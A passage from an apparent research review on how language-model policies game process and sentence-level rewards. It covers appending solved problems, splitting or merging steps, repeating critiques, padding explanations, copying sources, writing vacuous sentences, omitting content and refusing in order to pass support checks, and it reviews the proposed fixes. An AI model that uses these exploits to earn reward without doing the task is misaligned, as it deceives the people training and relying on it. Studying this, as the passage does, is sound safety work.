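Tiwari and colleagues attribute the difference between the runs to the PRMs, saying that Skywork's rewards elaborate but wrong reasoning and Qwen's rewards saying nothing. But the runs also used different aggregation rules. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so its run used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen's PRM detects the first error, so its run used the lowest step score. An opening line followed by nothing should get a low estimated chance of success on an AIME problem. Because the PRM and the rule both changed, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

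The choice of problems also limits the result. The policy could solve almost none of them before training, so accuracy had little room to fall, and exploiting the scorer was nearly the only way to earn more reward. The runs show reward rising without any gain in correctness. The collapses that Cheng and colleagues recorded are better evidence that training on step scores destroys existing ability, because their policies started at around 40% accuracy.

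The more informative part of the study is a test of what the policy had learned under Skywork's PRM. The researchers took its answers to the 2025 AIME problems and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. If the policy had earned its reward through better reasoning, rewording should have made no difference. The average scores were:

- Untrained model: 0.246
- Trained policy: 0.641
- Trained policy, reworded: 0.472

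Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. But content that raises the score without producing right answers is not an improvement either, so 43% is probably a lower bound on how much of the gain came from exploits. The comparison lacks one control, the score of the untrained model's answers after rewording. Including it would probably have made little difference, since rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 under the larger Skywork PRM.

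The contrast between 0.02 and 0.169 matters more than the percentage. Wording appears to have little effect on the scores of ordinary solutions, but it substantially raises the scores of text that a policy has learned to write for the scorer. The two figures come from PRMs of different sizes, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences that raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked well against the smallest PRM, slightly against Skywork's larger one and not at all against Qwen's.

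### A scorer that explains its judgements

The PRMs in those runs output only a number. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM in two versions. One judges each step without explanation, and the other writes an explanation before each judgement. Both finish with a verdict on the whole solution. To make the training labels, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step, without using human labels or known answers.

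The bare version scored higher on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 67.5 against 65.7 for the explaining version and 61.9 for GPT-4o. F1 here balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones. The explaining version worked better as a reward. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the overall verdicts, its average accuracy on 500 MATH problems and the 2024 and 2025 AIME was 41.13% with the explaining version and 34.0% with the bare one. Similarly, Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM trained without labels was only about as good as supervised PRMs at picking the best of several answers, but was much harder to exploit. A benchmark of judging ability is therefore a poor guide to how a scorer will behave as a reward.

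Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of turning the explaining scorer's output into a reward. The last in the table comes from *RL Tango* (2025), a method that trains a policy and a scorer together. Accuracy is averaged over the same three benchmarks.

| Reward | How it works | Accuracy (%) | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 1 if the overall verdict is "correct", otherwise 0 | 41.13 | Appending a solved problem |
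| Verdict plus step average | 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × share of steps judged correct | Lowest of the four | Step inflation |
| Selective step credit | Verdict only, but a token gets its advantage only if the judgement of its step agrees | 44.0 | Step inflation |
| Divided step scores | 0.8 × verdict advantage + 0.2 × advantage from step scores divided by the number of steps | 41.19 | Step collapse |
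| Known answers, for comparison | 1 if the answer matches, otherwise 0 | 38 | None reported |

Selective step credit reinforces only the tokens in a solution's correct steps when the solution has a positive advantage, and penalises only the tokens in its wrong steps when the advantage is negative. All other tokens get zero credit.

Oddly, a learned verdict beat an exact check of the answer, though the margins are small. Each AIME has 30 problems, so solving one more moves the average by 1.1 points, and the gap between selective credit and the plain verdict is less than three problems. The verdict-only reward also did better across six benchmarks, averaging 47.4% against 43.9% for known answers.

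A separate scorer at least held up better than rewards taken from the policy's own output. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded agreement with the most common answer among 16 attempts, accuracy at first stayed close to that of the run trained on known answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps as the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Training that rewarded the policy's own confidence, a method they reran from earlier work, also collapsed.

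### Solving a different problem

The high accuracies all depend on rules that Rahman and colleagues added after policies exploited the scorer. In the first runs, the reward was the scorer's verdict alone, regardless of the response's format. With either step-judging scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, and accuracy on MATH and AIME dropped to nearly zero. Policies didn't exploit a verdict-only scorer until about training step 400.

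The policy had learned to append a problem it could solve. One question asks how many minutes a nine-kilometre walk takes at a certain speed, including a coffee stop, and the correct answer is 204. The policy worked out an intermediate speed and answered 2.5. It then wrote out an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −½, solved it correctly, and repeated it. The scorer judged the response as a whole and gave it 1.0.

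Written explanations did not prevent this. The fix was a program, separate from the scorer, that gives a response zero unless it contains exactly one marked answer and one boxed expression, with nothing after the answer.

### Splitting steps and merging them

With the step average in the reward, policies split their work into smaller and smaller steps. In one problem, the task is to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270, reaching the correct answer, 70, both times. The later solution used nine steps to convert the two numbers to base 10, while the earlier one used two.

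Splitting steps barely raises the reward in absolute terms. If the scorer marks one step wrong in each version, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, and the reward rises from 0.979 to 0.990. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all the responses in a group get a positive verdict, and half of them split their steps. The difference of 0.011 then becomes an advantage of +1 for the split responses and −1 for the others, the same size as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. The incentive to split steps is therefore strongest on problems that the policy already solves every time, where there is no other difference to learn from.

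Selective step credit had the same problem for another reason. As solutions grew longer, the scorer evaluated them poorly and marked few steps wrong. The selective rule penalises a failed solution only in the steps marked wrong, so a long failed solution avoids nearly all of its penalty, while a long successful one keeps nearly all of its credit. Rahman and colleagues saw the number of steps grow throughout training.

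The rule from *RL Tango* instead encourages fewer steps. Each step earns +1 if the scorer judges it correct and −1 if not, divided by the number of steps in the response. The division is meant to remove any preference for more or fewer steps, but in Rahman and colleagues' runs, the policy ended up putting its whole solution into a single step.

They explain that a single correct step earns 1 while ten correct steps earn only 0.1 each, which is incomplete because the ten also add up to 1. Training favours the single step because the trainer, as in the step-level GRPO of *DeepSeekMath*, normalises the step rewards across the group before adding them up. Suppose four responses have ten correct steps each and a fifth has one. The pooled mean is about 0.12 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the single step gets +6.3, while each of the other steps gets about −0.16, or −1.6 in total for a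 ten-step response. The update therefore strongly favours the response that didn't separate its steps, even though all five are entirely correct.

The scorer made this exploit less likely to be penalized. It tried to split the single step into parts and usually marked the first part correct, so the response kept earning a positive reward.

*RL Tango* uses the same formula but gives it less weight. Rahman and colleagues use a fixed weight of 0.2. With GRPO, *RL Tango* starts the weight of the step scores at 0.1 and decays it to 0.001, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking late in training. Both methods create an incentive to merge steps, but in *RL Tango* it weakens as the weight decays.

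Step inflation under selective credit and the collapse to a single step both occurred in runs without a penalty on the number of steps, and Rahman and colleagues' remedy is to add one. The 44.0% for selective credit presumably comes from a run with that penalty. But the two exploits need opposite penalties. A penalty on each step would discourage splitting and make merging even more attractive, so the designer has to know whether a given reward encourages splitting or merging, or else penalise any step count outside a normal range.

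### Repeating the same critique

Wang and colleagues, whose policy compares two responses and learned to repeat identical critiques, used a different kind of scorer. GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, extracts the main points from the policy's critique and from a human-written one, then measures how well they match. On a small test set of 49 critiques, GPT-5-mini agreed with the researchers' own labels 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the human one, and 49% of the time when it judged the critique directly.

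The policy still exploited the process reward, even though the critique earned it only if the match exceeded 0.5 and the policy had also picked the right response.

Repetition shouldn't help under this measure, which combines precision (the share of the policy's points that the human also made) with coverage. It likely helped because the scorer counted each copy as a separate point. Suppose the human made two points, and the policy makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, coverage is 0.5 and the combined score is 0.33, which is below the threshold, so the critique earns nothing. If the policy writes the matching point four more times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 0.625 and the combined score to 0.56, which is above the threshold.

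Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions so that it first checks whether the critique repeats an argument. This improves the scorer, and a language model should also recognise a reworded copy, which exact matching can't. But someone had to read the critiques and notice the repetition before they knew to add this check.

### Retraining or repairing the scorer

A fixed scorer can also become less accurate as the policy's text moves away from what the scorer was trained on. Wang and colleagues had human critiques for only part of their data, so they trained a second model to predict the reward for the rest. When they froze this model, its accuracy declined steadily during policy training. Updating it at every step on the newest critiques kept it accurate, and the policy also performed better.

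*RL Tango* trains the scorer with reinforcement learning alongside the policy, updating the scorer once for every three policy updates. The scorer writes out its judgement of each step and earns a reward if its overall verdict matches the known answer. After 200 policy updates, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with known answers alone. The gain was about 7 points on each of the two larger benchmarks, where chance affects scores less.

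A small experiment in the same paper suggests that updating the scorer was essential. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so every step could be checked exactly. With a frozen scorer, the policy made no progress for the first 20 training steps and finished below a policy trained without a scorer. So a poor step scorer can be worse than none, even when the reward also uses known answers.

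Updating the scorer during training fixes its errors but doesn't change how step scores add up, so a model can still gain reward by padding its solution with correct but unnecessary steps. *RL Tango* trains its scorer only on whether its overall verdict was right. Nothing in that training marks a correct step as unnecessary, so the scorer doesn't learn to score padding lower.

Another approach is to use a trained PRM's internal activity to correct its scores. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) suspected that PRMs pick up on features unrelated to correctness, such as stock phrases or step length. In one of their examples, a PRM gave 0.973 to a step containing the impossible condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then looked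 for features that were unusually active in wrong steps with high scores. To correct a score, they set those features to each of their usual values in turn, recomputed the score each time and took a weighted average.

The correction helped when the PRM guided a search through possible solutions. Averaged over six combinations of policy and PRM, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on grade-school problems. But the correction lowered the scores of the overrated steps by only about 0.04. That can be enough to change which of two close candidates a search selects, but a policy trained on the sum of its step scores would gain almost as much from a wrong step scored 0.93 as from one scored 0.97. Song and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected scores, and such a policy could also find weaknesses that did not appear in the text they analysed.

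### Which errors a policy can exploit

Of these experiments, only the last-letter task had an exact check of the reasoning to compare the scorer with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses an artificial task that also has one. The policy explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that decided it, and a program can compute exactly which features did. The exact reward falls if the explanation omits a deciding feature or includes an irrelevant one. It therefore measures whether each part of the explanation was needed, which a PRM trained on correctness doesn't. Training on this reward worked, as the earlier comparison of exact and weakened checks showed.

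The researchers then degraded the scorer in different ways, one at a time. One version checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. Naming extra features can't lower that score, and the policies in two runs ended up naming 7.5 and 8.6 features on average. In one late example, the policy named eight features when three settled the decision. The explanations were not unusually long, so a length check would have missed the padding. Another version counted only how many of the deciding features the explanation included. Its score was 0.974 at the end of training, while the true score was 0.692.

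Other defects did less damage. Random mistakes weakened the learning signal but did not produce an exploit. Scorers that blurred similar features together and language model judges did no harm, because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. This suggests that a scorer can be imperfect but must not overrate anything the policy can easily produce.

The paper also proposes a way to check for this before training, which is to build pairs of explanations with known true scores and count how often a scorer prefers the worse one. The "is it enough?" scorer did so for 21% of pairs, and a scorer that looked only at the final decision did so for 50%, which is chance level. These error rates, together with the direction of the errors and a short pilot run, predicted what kind of failure would follow. They did not reliably predict the size of the damage, which varied between replications.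 All the policies were small, at around 4 billion parameters.

The check caught padding because its test pairs included padded explanations. A similar check for a mathematics PRM would need examples of copied steps, appended problems and one-line replies, and it would miss any exploit that nobody had thought to include.

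## How do policies game sentence-level rewards for factuality and relevance?

Most open questions that call for several paragraphs have no known answer, unlike mathematics problems, where the answer gives an independent check on the step scores. Researchers therefore score individual sentences or claims for qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy. Policies trained on these scores have left out useful content, added true but off-topic facts, copied their sources and written sentences with almost no content.

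### Three scorers for one answer

Wu and colleagues, whose toxicity reward cancels when summed, also built a reward for answering ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages. Their policy was T5-large, an early Google language model, which they had fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators marked the errors in its output, and the researchers trained three scorers on those marks:

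- Relevance: a program cuts the answer at the end of each sentence and at every comma and semicolon. Each piece earns +1, or −1 if the scorer finds it irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- Factuality: each whole sentence earns +1, or −1 if the scorer finds a claim that the passages contradict or do not support.
- Completeness: the answer as a whole earns one number, which is higher when it leaves out less of the information it should contain.

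The combined reward is:

0.3 × (sum of relevance scores) + 0.5 × (sum of factuality scores) + 0.3 × (completeness score) − KL penalty

This reward worked reasonably well. On test questions, the share of sentences that the scorer judged factual rose from 74.9% to 81.6%, while the share of relevant pieces stayed at 51.3%. Human annotators also found fewer factual errors. They preferred this policy's answers in 30.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on a single overall preference score, and the other policy's answers in 24.5%.

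Wu and colleagues then removed one scorer at a time. The table gives results on development questions. The lengths are probably in tokens, with a limit of 200.

| Reward | Relevant pieces (%) | Factual sentences (%) | Completeness score | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.4 | 73.5 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three scorers | 51.6 | 82.5 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9 | 77.1 | 0.742 | 179 |
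| Without factuality | 71.6 | 64.0 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5 | 79.9 | 0.123 | 94 |

The policy trained without the relevance reward copied long stretches of the passages. When asked what it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012, it recounted the whole salvage operation and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. The policy trained without the factuality reward answered the same question in one sentence, giving $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship, although in the passage this figure also covers compensation, towing and scrapping.

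Wu and colleagues describe the answers of a policy trained without the completeness reward as concise and factual but missing relevant information. The measured effect was mild, with answers about 3% shorter than before training. The completeness score was less than half of what the full reward achieved, though still above its starting value. The share of factual sentences was also lower than with all three scorers. In the published sample, the policy gives a sister ship's delivery date as the Costa Concordia's.

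Removing the factuality reward caused the largest loss of information. The completeness score fell below its starting value even though the policy was still rewarded for completeness, so the relevance reward must have been pushing the policy to leave out information.

### What one more sentence earns

The relevance and factuality scores add up over segments, so a policy can raise its reward by changing the number of segments. Before weighting, a segment that passes with probability p adds an average of 2p − 1 to the reward, which is positive when p is above 0.5. Before reinforcement learning, 73.5% of sentences passed the factuality scorer, so with a weight of 0.5 the average sentence added about 0.24. Splitting it into two sentences that were just as likely to pass would have added another 0.24.

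If the policy writes "Robert Borden was a lawyer who led Canada from 1911 to 1920" and the sentence passes both scorers, it earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The same facts in three short sentences earn 2.4: "Robert Borden was a lawyer. He became Canada's leader in 1911. He left office in 1920." Adding a comma that creates one more relevant piece earns another 0.3. The improvement in completeness over all of training, from 0.065 to 0.266, raised the reward by only 0.06.

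The formula creates this incentive to fragment text, but Wu and colleagues do not report that their policy responded to it. Its answers were only about 5% longer than before training, and the published samples contain ordinary sentences. The relevance scorer may have discouraged splitting, because it penalises repetition and incoherence. The KL penalty was also fairly strong. At its weight of 0.3, an extra comma worth 0.3 increases the net reward only until the policy is about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to write it. In mathematics, Rahman and colleagues' policy did split its text, doubling its number of steps.

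The way the trainer combines sentence scores determines whether a policy gains from splitting sentences or leaving out content. The table compares four rules on an answer with three supported sentences and one unsupported sentence. The "share" is the fraction of sentences that are supported, and the all-or-nothing rule gives 1 only if every sentence is supported.

| Answer | Sum of +1 and −1 | −1 per error | Share | All-or-nothing |
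| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three supported, one unsupported | 2 | −1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Unsupported sentence removed | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each supported sentence split in two | 5 | −1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| One supported sentence and nothing else | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only summing sentence rewards gives three supported sentences a higher reward than one. Under the other rules, a single safe sentence earns the maximum, so adding another can lower the reward but not raise it. Removing a false sentence improves the response, but omission becomes an exploit when the policy also drops accurate, useful sentences because they might fail the check.

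Omission did occur in training. Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Factual sentences (%) | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 110 | 86.0 | 0.241 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 81.6 | 0.139 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 76.0 | −0.231 |

A small change in the relevance weight can determine whether a background sentence raises the total reward. Suppose the sentence has a 90% chance of passing the factuality scorer and contains three pieces, each with a 30% chance of passing the relevance scorer. On average it earns 0.4 for factuality and loses 1.2 times the relevance weight. The net reward is +0.16 at a weight of 0.2, +0.04 at 0.3 and −0.08 at 0.4, so at 0.4 the policy does better without the sentence. The policy could also reduce the relevance penalty by removing the commas, which merges three failing pieces into one.

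The shorter answers were also less factual, because they left out background sentences drawn from the passages, which are seldom wrong. More than 80% of the factual errors that annotators marked were in sentences that answered the question directly.

### Fewer claims, or claims about something else

Later studies trained larger models against stricter checks of factual accuracy. They checked the individual sentences or claims in each answer and combined the results into one reward. That reward is no denser than an outcome reward, but the incentives in the table still apply.

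*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the all-or-nothing rule, which rewards an answer only if it has no unsupported sentence. Before training, its 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers contained 16 factual sentences on average, and 21% of answers had no unsupported sentence. If sentences were equally reliable and independent, each would have about a 91% chance of being supported. An answer with eight such sentences would then earn the reward 46% of the time, and an answer with one would earn it 91% of the time.

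In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, response length fell sharply within a few updates. Adding a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge stopped the policy from cutting its answers to almost nothing, but the policies still wrote less. The table also shows coverage, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a question-specific checklist the answer includes.

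| Model | Fully supported answers (%) | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, before training | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Qwen, all-or-nothing reward | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Llama, before training | 20.6 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Llama, all-or-nothing reward | 51.2 | 0.163 | 8.6 |

Training also hurt performance on tasks that the reward did not cover. On creative-writing prompts, the Qwen model's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

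Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe a different exploit in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer open questions without source documents. A language model extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against web search results. If F of the T claims were correct, the factuality reward was F / (T + 1).

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed. But in their ablation, the number of claims per answer fell only from about 46 to 40, and the number of correct claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The 1 in the reward's denominator may have limited the drop, because an answer with one claim earns at most 0.5, while an answer with ten can earn 0.91.

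The answers nevertheless got worse. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred them to the untrained model's answers in only 43.5% of comparisons. The factuality reward doesn't depend on whether a claim answers the question, so the policy could earn it with true statements on an easier subject. In an early experiment, the researchers asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" The policy answered that he is an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

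Chen and colleagues tested adding two terms to the reward, one for detail and one for relevance. The detail term is a weight times the logarithm of 1 + F. The relevance term adds 0.1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model.

| Reward | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
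| Factuality only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Factuality and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Factuality and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The relevance term raised the win rate by about 11 points and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. With the heavier detail weight, the policy wrote 88% more correct claims than the untrained model, but the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, going from 29 to 44 correct claims adds 0.041 to the reward, as much as a 41-point increase in the chance of winning the relevance comparison. Adding general facts is much easier than raising the win rate by that much.

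The effect of the small detail weight is harder to explain. Going from 30 to 38 correct claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, yet the win rate fell by almost 7 points. Some of that drop may be random variation between training runs.

### Copying the sources

When an assistant answers from retrieved documents, a common reward is the share of its sentences that the documents support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that a policy can raise this share by copying from the documents, since a passage almost always supports a sentence taken from it.

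A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words fall within exact matches of five or more words from the passages, and as authored otherwise. A separate language model, the checker, estimates the probability that the passages support each sentence, and a sentence counts as supported if that probability is at least 0.5. On one set of questions, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B had authored and 4.2% of those it had copied. Among 131,087 human-labeled sentences from another dataset, 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones were labeled as containing errors.

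The reward depends on the share of copied sentences, ρ (rho), as follows:

reward = (support rate of authored sentences) + ρ × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of authored sentences)

In the Qwen figures, the support rate is 0.847 for authored sentences and 0.958 for copied ones. If the policy goes from copying 40% of its sentences to copying 80%, the reward rises from 0.89 to 0.94, even though its authored sentences are no more reliable. A more accurate checker would not remove this incentive, because copied sentences are also more reliable according to the human labels. The reward measures how well the sources support the answer, and copying is the easiest way to increase that support.

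Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways, and the table gives results on the same question set. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts when given the question without the passages, such as "The song was released." in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous column gives the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, and exact match is the share of the known short answers that appear in the response.

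| Training | Reward | Exact match (%) | Words per answer | Copied words (%) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 73.5 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 72.8 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 36.9 | 11.8 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

With plain GRPO, the policy shrank its answers to about 14 words, most of them copied. Eventually, 81% of its answers contained no sentence it had written itself. These answers were worse, because the prompt asked for a complete answer in the model's own words and exact match fell by 18 points. Pham and colleagues note, however, that some applications prefer exact quotation.

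Llama-3.1-8B exploited the same reward in a different way. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." The reward reached 99.8, but exact match was 0.5%.

With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. Pham and colleagues argue that a larger penalty would only shrink the exploit along with the reward gain, because the policy would still shift toward whatever raises the reward.

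The copy penalty subtracted a multiple of the copied share from the reward. The multiple was the difference in support rates on the training questions, chosen so that copying would no longer have an advantage. The policy copied much less and refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." carries little risk because it can pass as a supported sentence. The checker can also accept it from the question alone, so these refusals probably account for most of the rise in vacuous sentences to 67.4%. Across all models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

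Copying also increased with direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer one answer in each pair of existing answers. When the preferred answer was the better-supported one, copied words rose to 53.4%. They still rose to 44.9% when the researchers matched the two answers in each pair on the amount of copied text.

### Credit only for self-written sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, called Authored-Sentence Credit, changes which sentences earn a reward and what the trainer compares them with. A sentence earns nothing if it is copied, vacuous or unsupported. Otherwise, if p is the checker's probability that the passages support it, it earns

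credit = 1 − ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1. The trainer then normalizes the credits across all sentences from the eight answers to a question, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each token's advantage is the normalized credit of its sentence.

An example in the paper shows why the comparison matters. Two answers each have two grounded sentences (authored, supported and not vacuous). The first also has a copied sentence, and the second has an unsupported one. Under the share rule, the first answer earns 1 and the second earns 0.67. The table gives the advantages, assuming full credit for each grounded sentence.

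| Sentence | GRPO on the share | Authored-Sentence Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded, alongside the copied sentence | +1 | +0.71 |
| Copied | +1 | −1.41 |
| Grounded, alongside the unsupported sentence | −1 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and penalises two good ones because it gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer. Pham and colleagues found that, among sentences with a nonzero advantage in answers sampled before training, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones, 58.8% of the vacuous ones and 75.5% of the grounded ones. The signal barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones.

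They compared the method with other rewards on four models and five question sets, which makes 20 combinations. All the methods in this comparison included a KL penalty. The "sentence reward" resembles the factuality reward of Wu and colleagues. It gives each supported sentence a credit of 1 and uses the same pooled comparison, but has no test for copying or vacuity. For Qwen3.5-9B, the averages over the five question sets were:

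| Training | Errors in authored sentences (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.65 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 4.9 |
| Share of supported sentences | 3.92 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Share with copy penalty | 0.92 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.09 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 11.8 |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.87 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 0.2 |

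With the copy penalty, the policy has the lowest error rate because it rarely attempts an answer, so the error rate alone is a poor measure of success. With the sentence reward, the policy copied more than the untrained model in all 20 combinations. Scoring each sentence separately therefore doesn't remove the incentive to copy.

Across the 20 combinations, Authored-Sentence Credit cut the error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals all fell in every combination. But on the other three models, the sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate, such as 10.7% against 10.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. The clearer advantage of Authored-Sentence Credit is that the policy wrote more in its own words without making more errors.

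The gain in overall quality was small. Two language-model judges preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 51.0% and 49.1% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Human annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12. In a separate blind test on Llama-3.1-8B, annotators found 33.2% of its authored sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

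Removing either test brought back the corresponding exploit on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, the share of copied words rose from 22.2% to 33.3%. Without the vacuity test, the vacuous share rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and errors doubled on expert questions the policy had not trained on.

A policy could still get around the copy test by rewording a source sentence slightly. Pham and colleagues looked for this and found that, in 17 of the 20 combinations, the trained model's answers contained fewer near-copies than the untrained model's. Sentence splitting is harder to rule out. An additional sentence does not raise any other sentence's advantage, so the reward doesn't accumulate as it would if sentence rewards were summed. But a sentence earns more credit when the checker is more confident, and a short sentence with a single fact is easier to confirm. Splitting would also raise the count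 of supported sentences, one of the paper's main measures of success.

### Precision against coverage

Most of these rewards measure precision, the share of the policy's output that is correct or supported. An answer can have perfect precision and still have low coverage, also called recall, which is the share of the information the reader needs that the answer includes.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, measured precision and recall on Qwen2.5-14B. When the reward was only the average truthfulness score of the claims, precision on one benchmark rose from 0.435 to 0.724 and recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. They call this loss of recall severe, but recall stayed about the same or rose slightly on their other two benchmarks. Judges still preferred the untrained model's answers on those two benchmarks, where the trained policy won only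 36.8% and 15.3% of comparisons. These results suggest that the answers lost something other than correct facts, perhaps relevance or readability.

A completeness reward addresses omission directly. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from the model before training, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones as a checklist. Rewarding the policy only for covering the checklist accurately raised recall slightly on the first benchmark, to 0.678, but lowered precision to 0.424. Weighting the checklist and truthfulness rewards equally gave a recall of 0.681 and a precision of 0.552, both better than before training. The checklist can contain only facts that the model already produced before training, so it doesn't reward the policy for supplying others.

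The checklists in *From Refuse to Richness* don't have this limit. Two commercial language models list the required and optional points for each question, and a third model merges the lists. Covering all the required points earns 0.8, and optional points count only after that. When this was the whole reward, Qwen's factual sentences per answer rose from 16 to 36, and fully supported answers fell from 21.4% to 9.7%. The best compromise was

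0.5 × (1 if every sentence is supported) + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's)

With this reward, coverage rose from 0.459 to 0.499 on Qwen and from 0.364 to 0.461 on the Llama model. The share of fully supported answers also rose, to 27.3% on Qwen and 38.2% on Llama. Because the reward sums its terms, a policy still earns credit for coverage when its answer includes one unsupported sentence, which encourages attempting a full answer.

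Counting correct claims can replace a checklist and takes less work, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, adding a claim count to a precision reward raised recall from 0.472 to 0.616 and the win rate on another benchmark from 29.6% to 70.3%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a similar term lowered the win rate. The count probably helps when the policy is writing too little and hurts when it can add facts on other subjects. Wang and colleagues tested a count together with a relevance term on Qwen. Factual sentences rose from 16.0 to 19.9 per answer, but coverage of what the question required fell from 0.459 to 0.418.

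A relevance term reduces the reward for drifting to another subject, but it doesn't identify what the answer is missing. It can also be too weak to matter. With the Llama model, the same combination still cut factual sentences from 19.4 to 8.9 per answer, because the relevance term was worth at most 0.1 and the all-or-nothing term was worth 1.

**Credit per sentence** keeps good sentences from being penalized for bad ones, and combined with Pham and colleagues' tests, it also removes the reward for copying and writing empty sentences. It doesn't measure completeness. On the three question sets with reference answers, coverage rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. It also doesn't reward the policy for admitting that the passages lack an answer. The trained policies answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused. On those questions, the judge usually preferred the refusal,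 and the new answers won only 32.3% of 181 comparisons. Credit per sentence doesn't measure relevance either, so a supported sentence about a side topic gets as much credit as one that answers the question. But the policy can't drift as far as it did with Leon Wildes, because it must stay within passages retrieved for the question.

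## Do KL penalties and entropy bonuses reward longer or shorter text?

Pham and colleagues' KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the policy's answers still got shorter. Trainers usually add a KL penalty or an entropy bonus to keep training stable, and don't think of either as part of the task. But both change the reward at every token, so both can favour a particular length. At each token, the KL penalty subtracts β times the log-ratio (the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's), and the entropy bonus adds α times the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if every token is equally likely.

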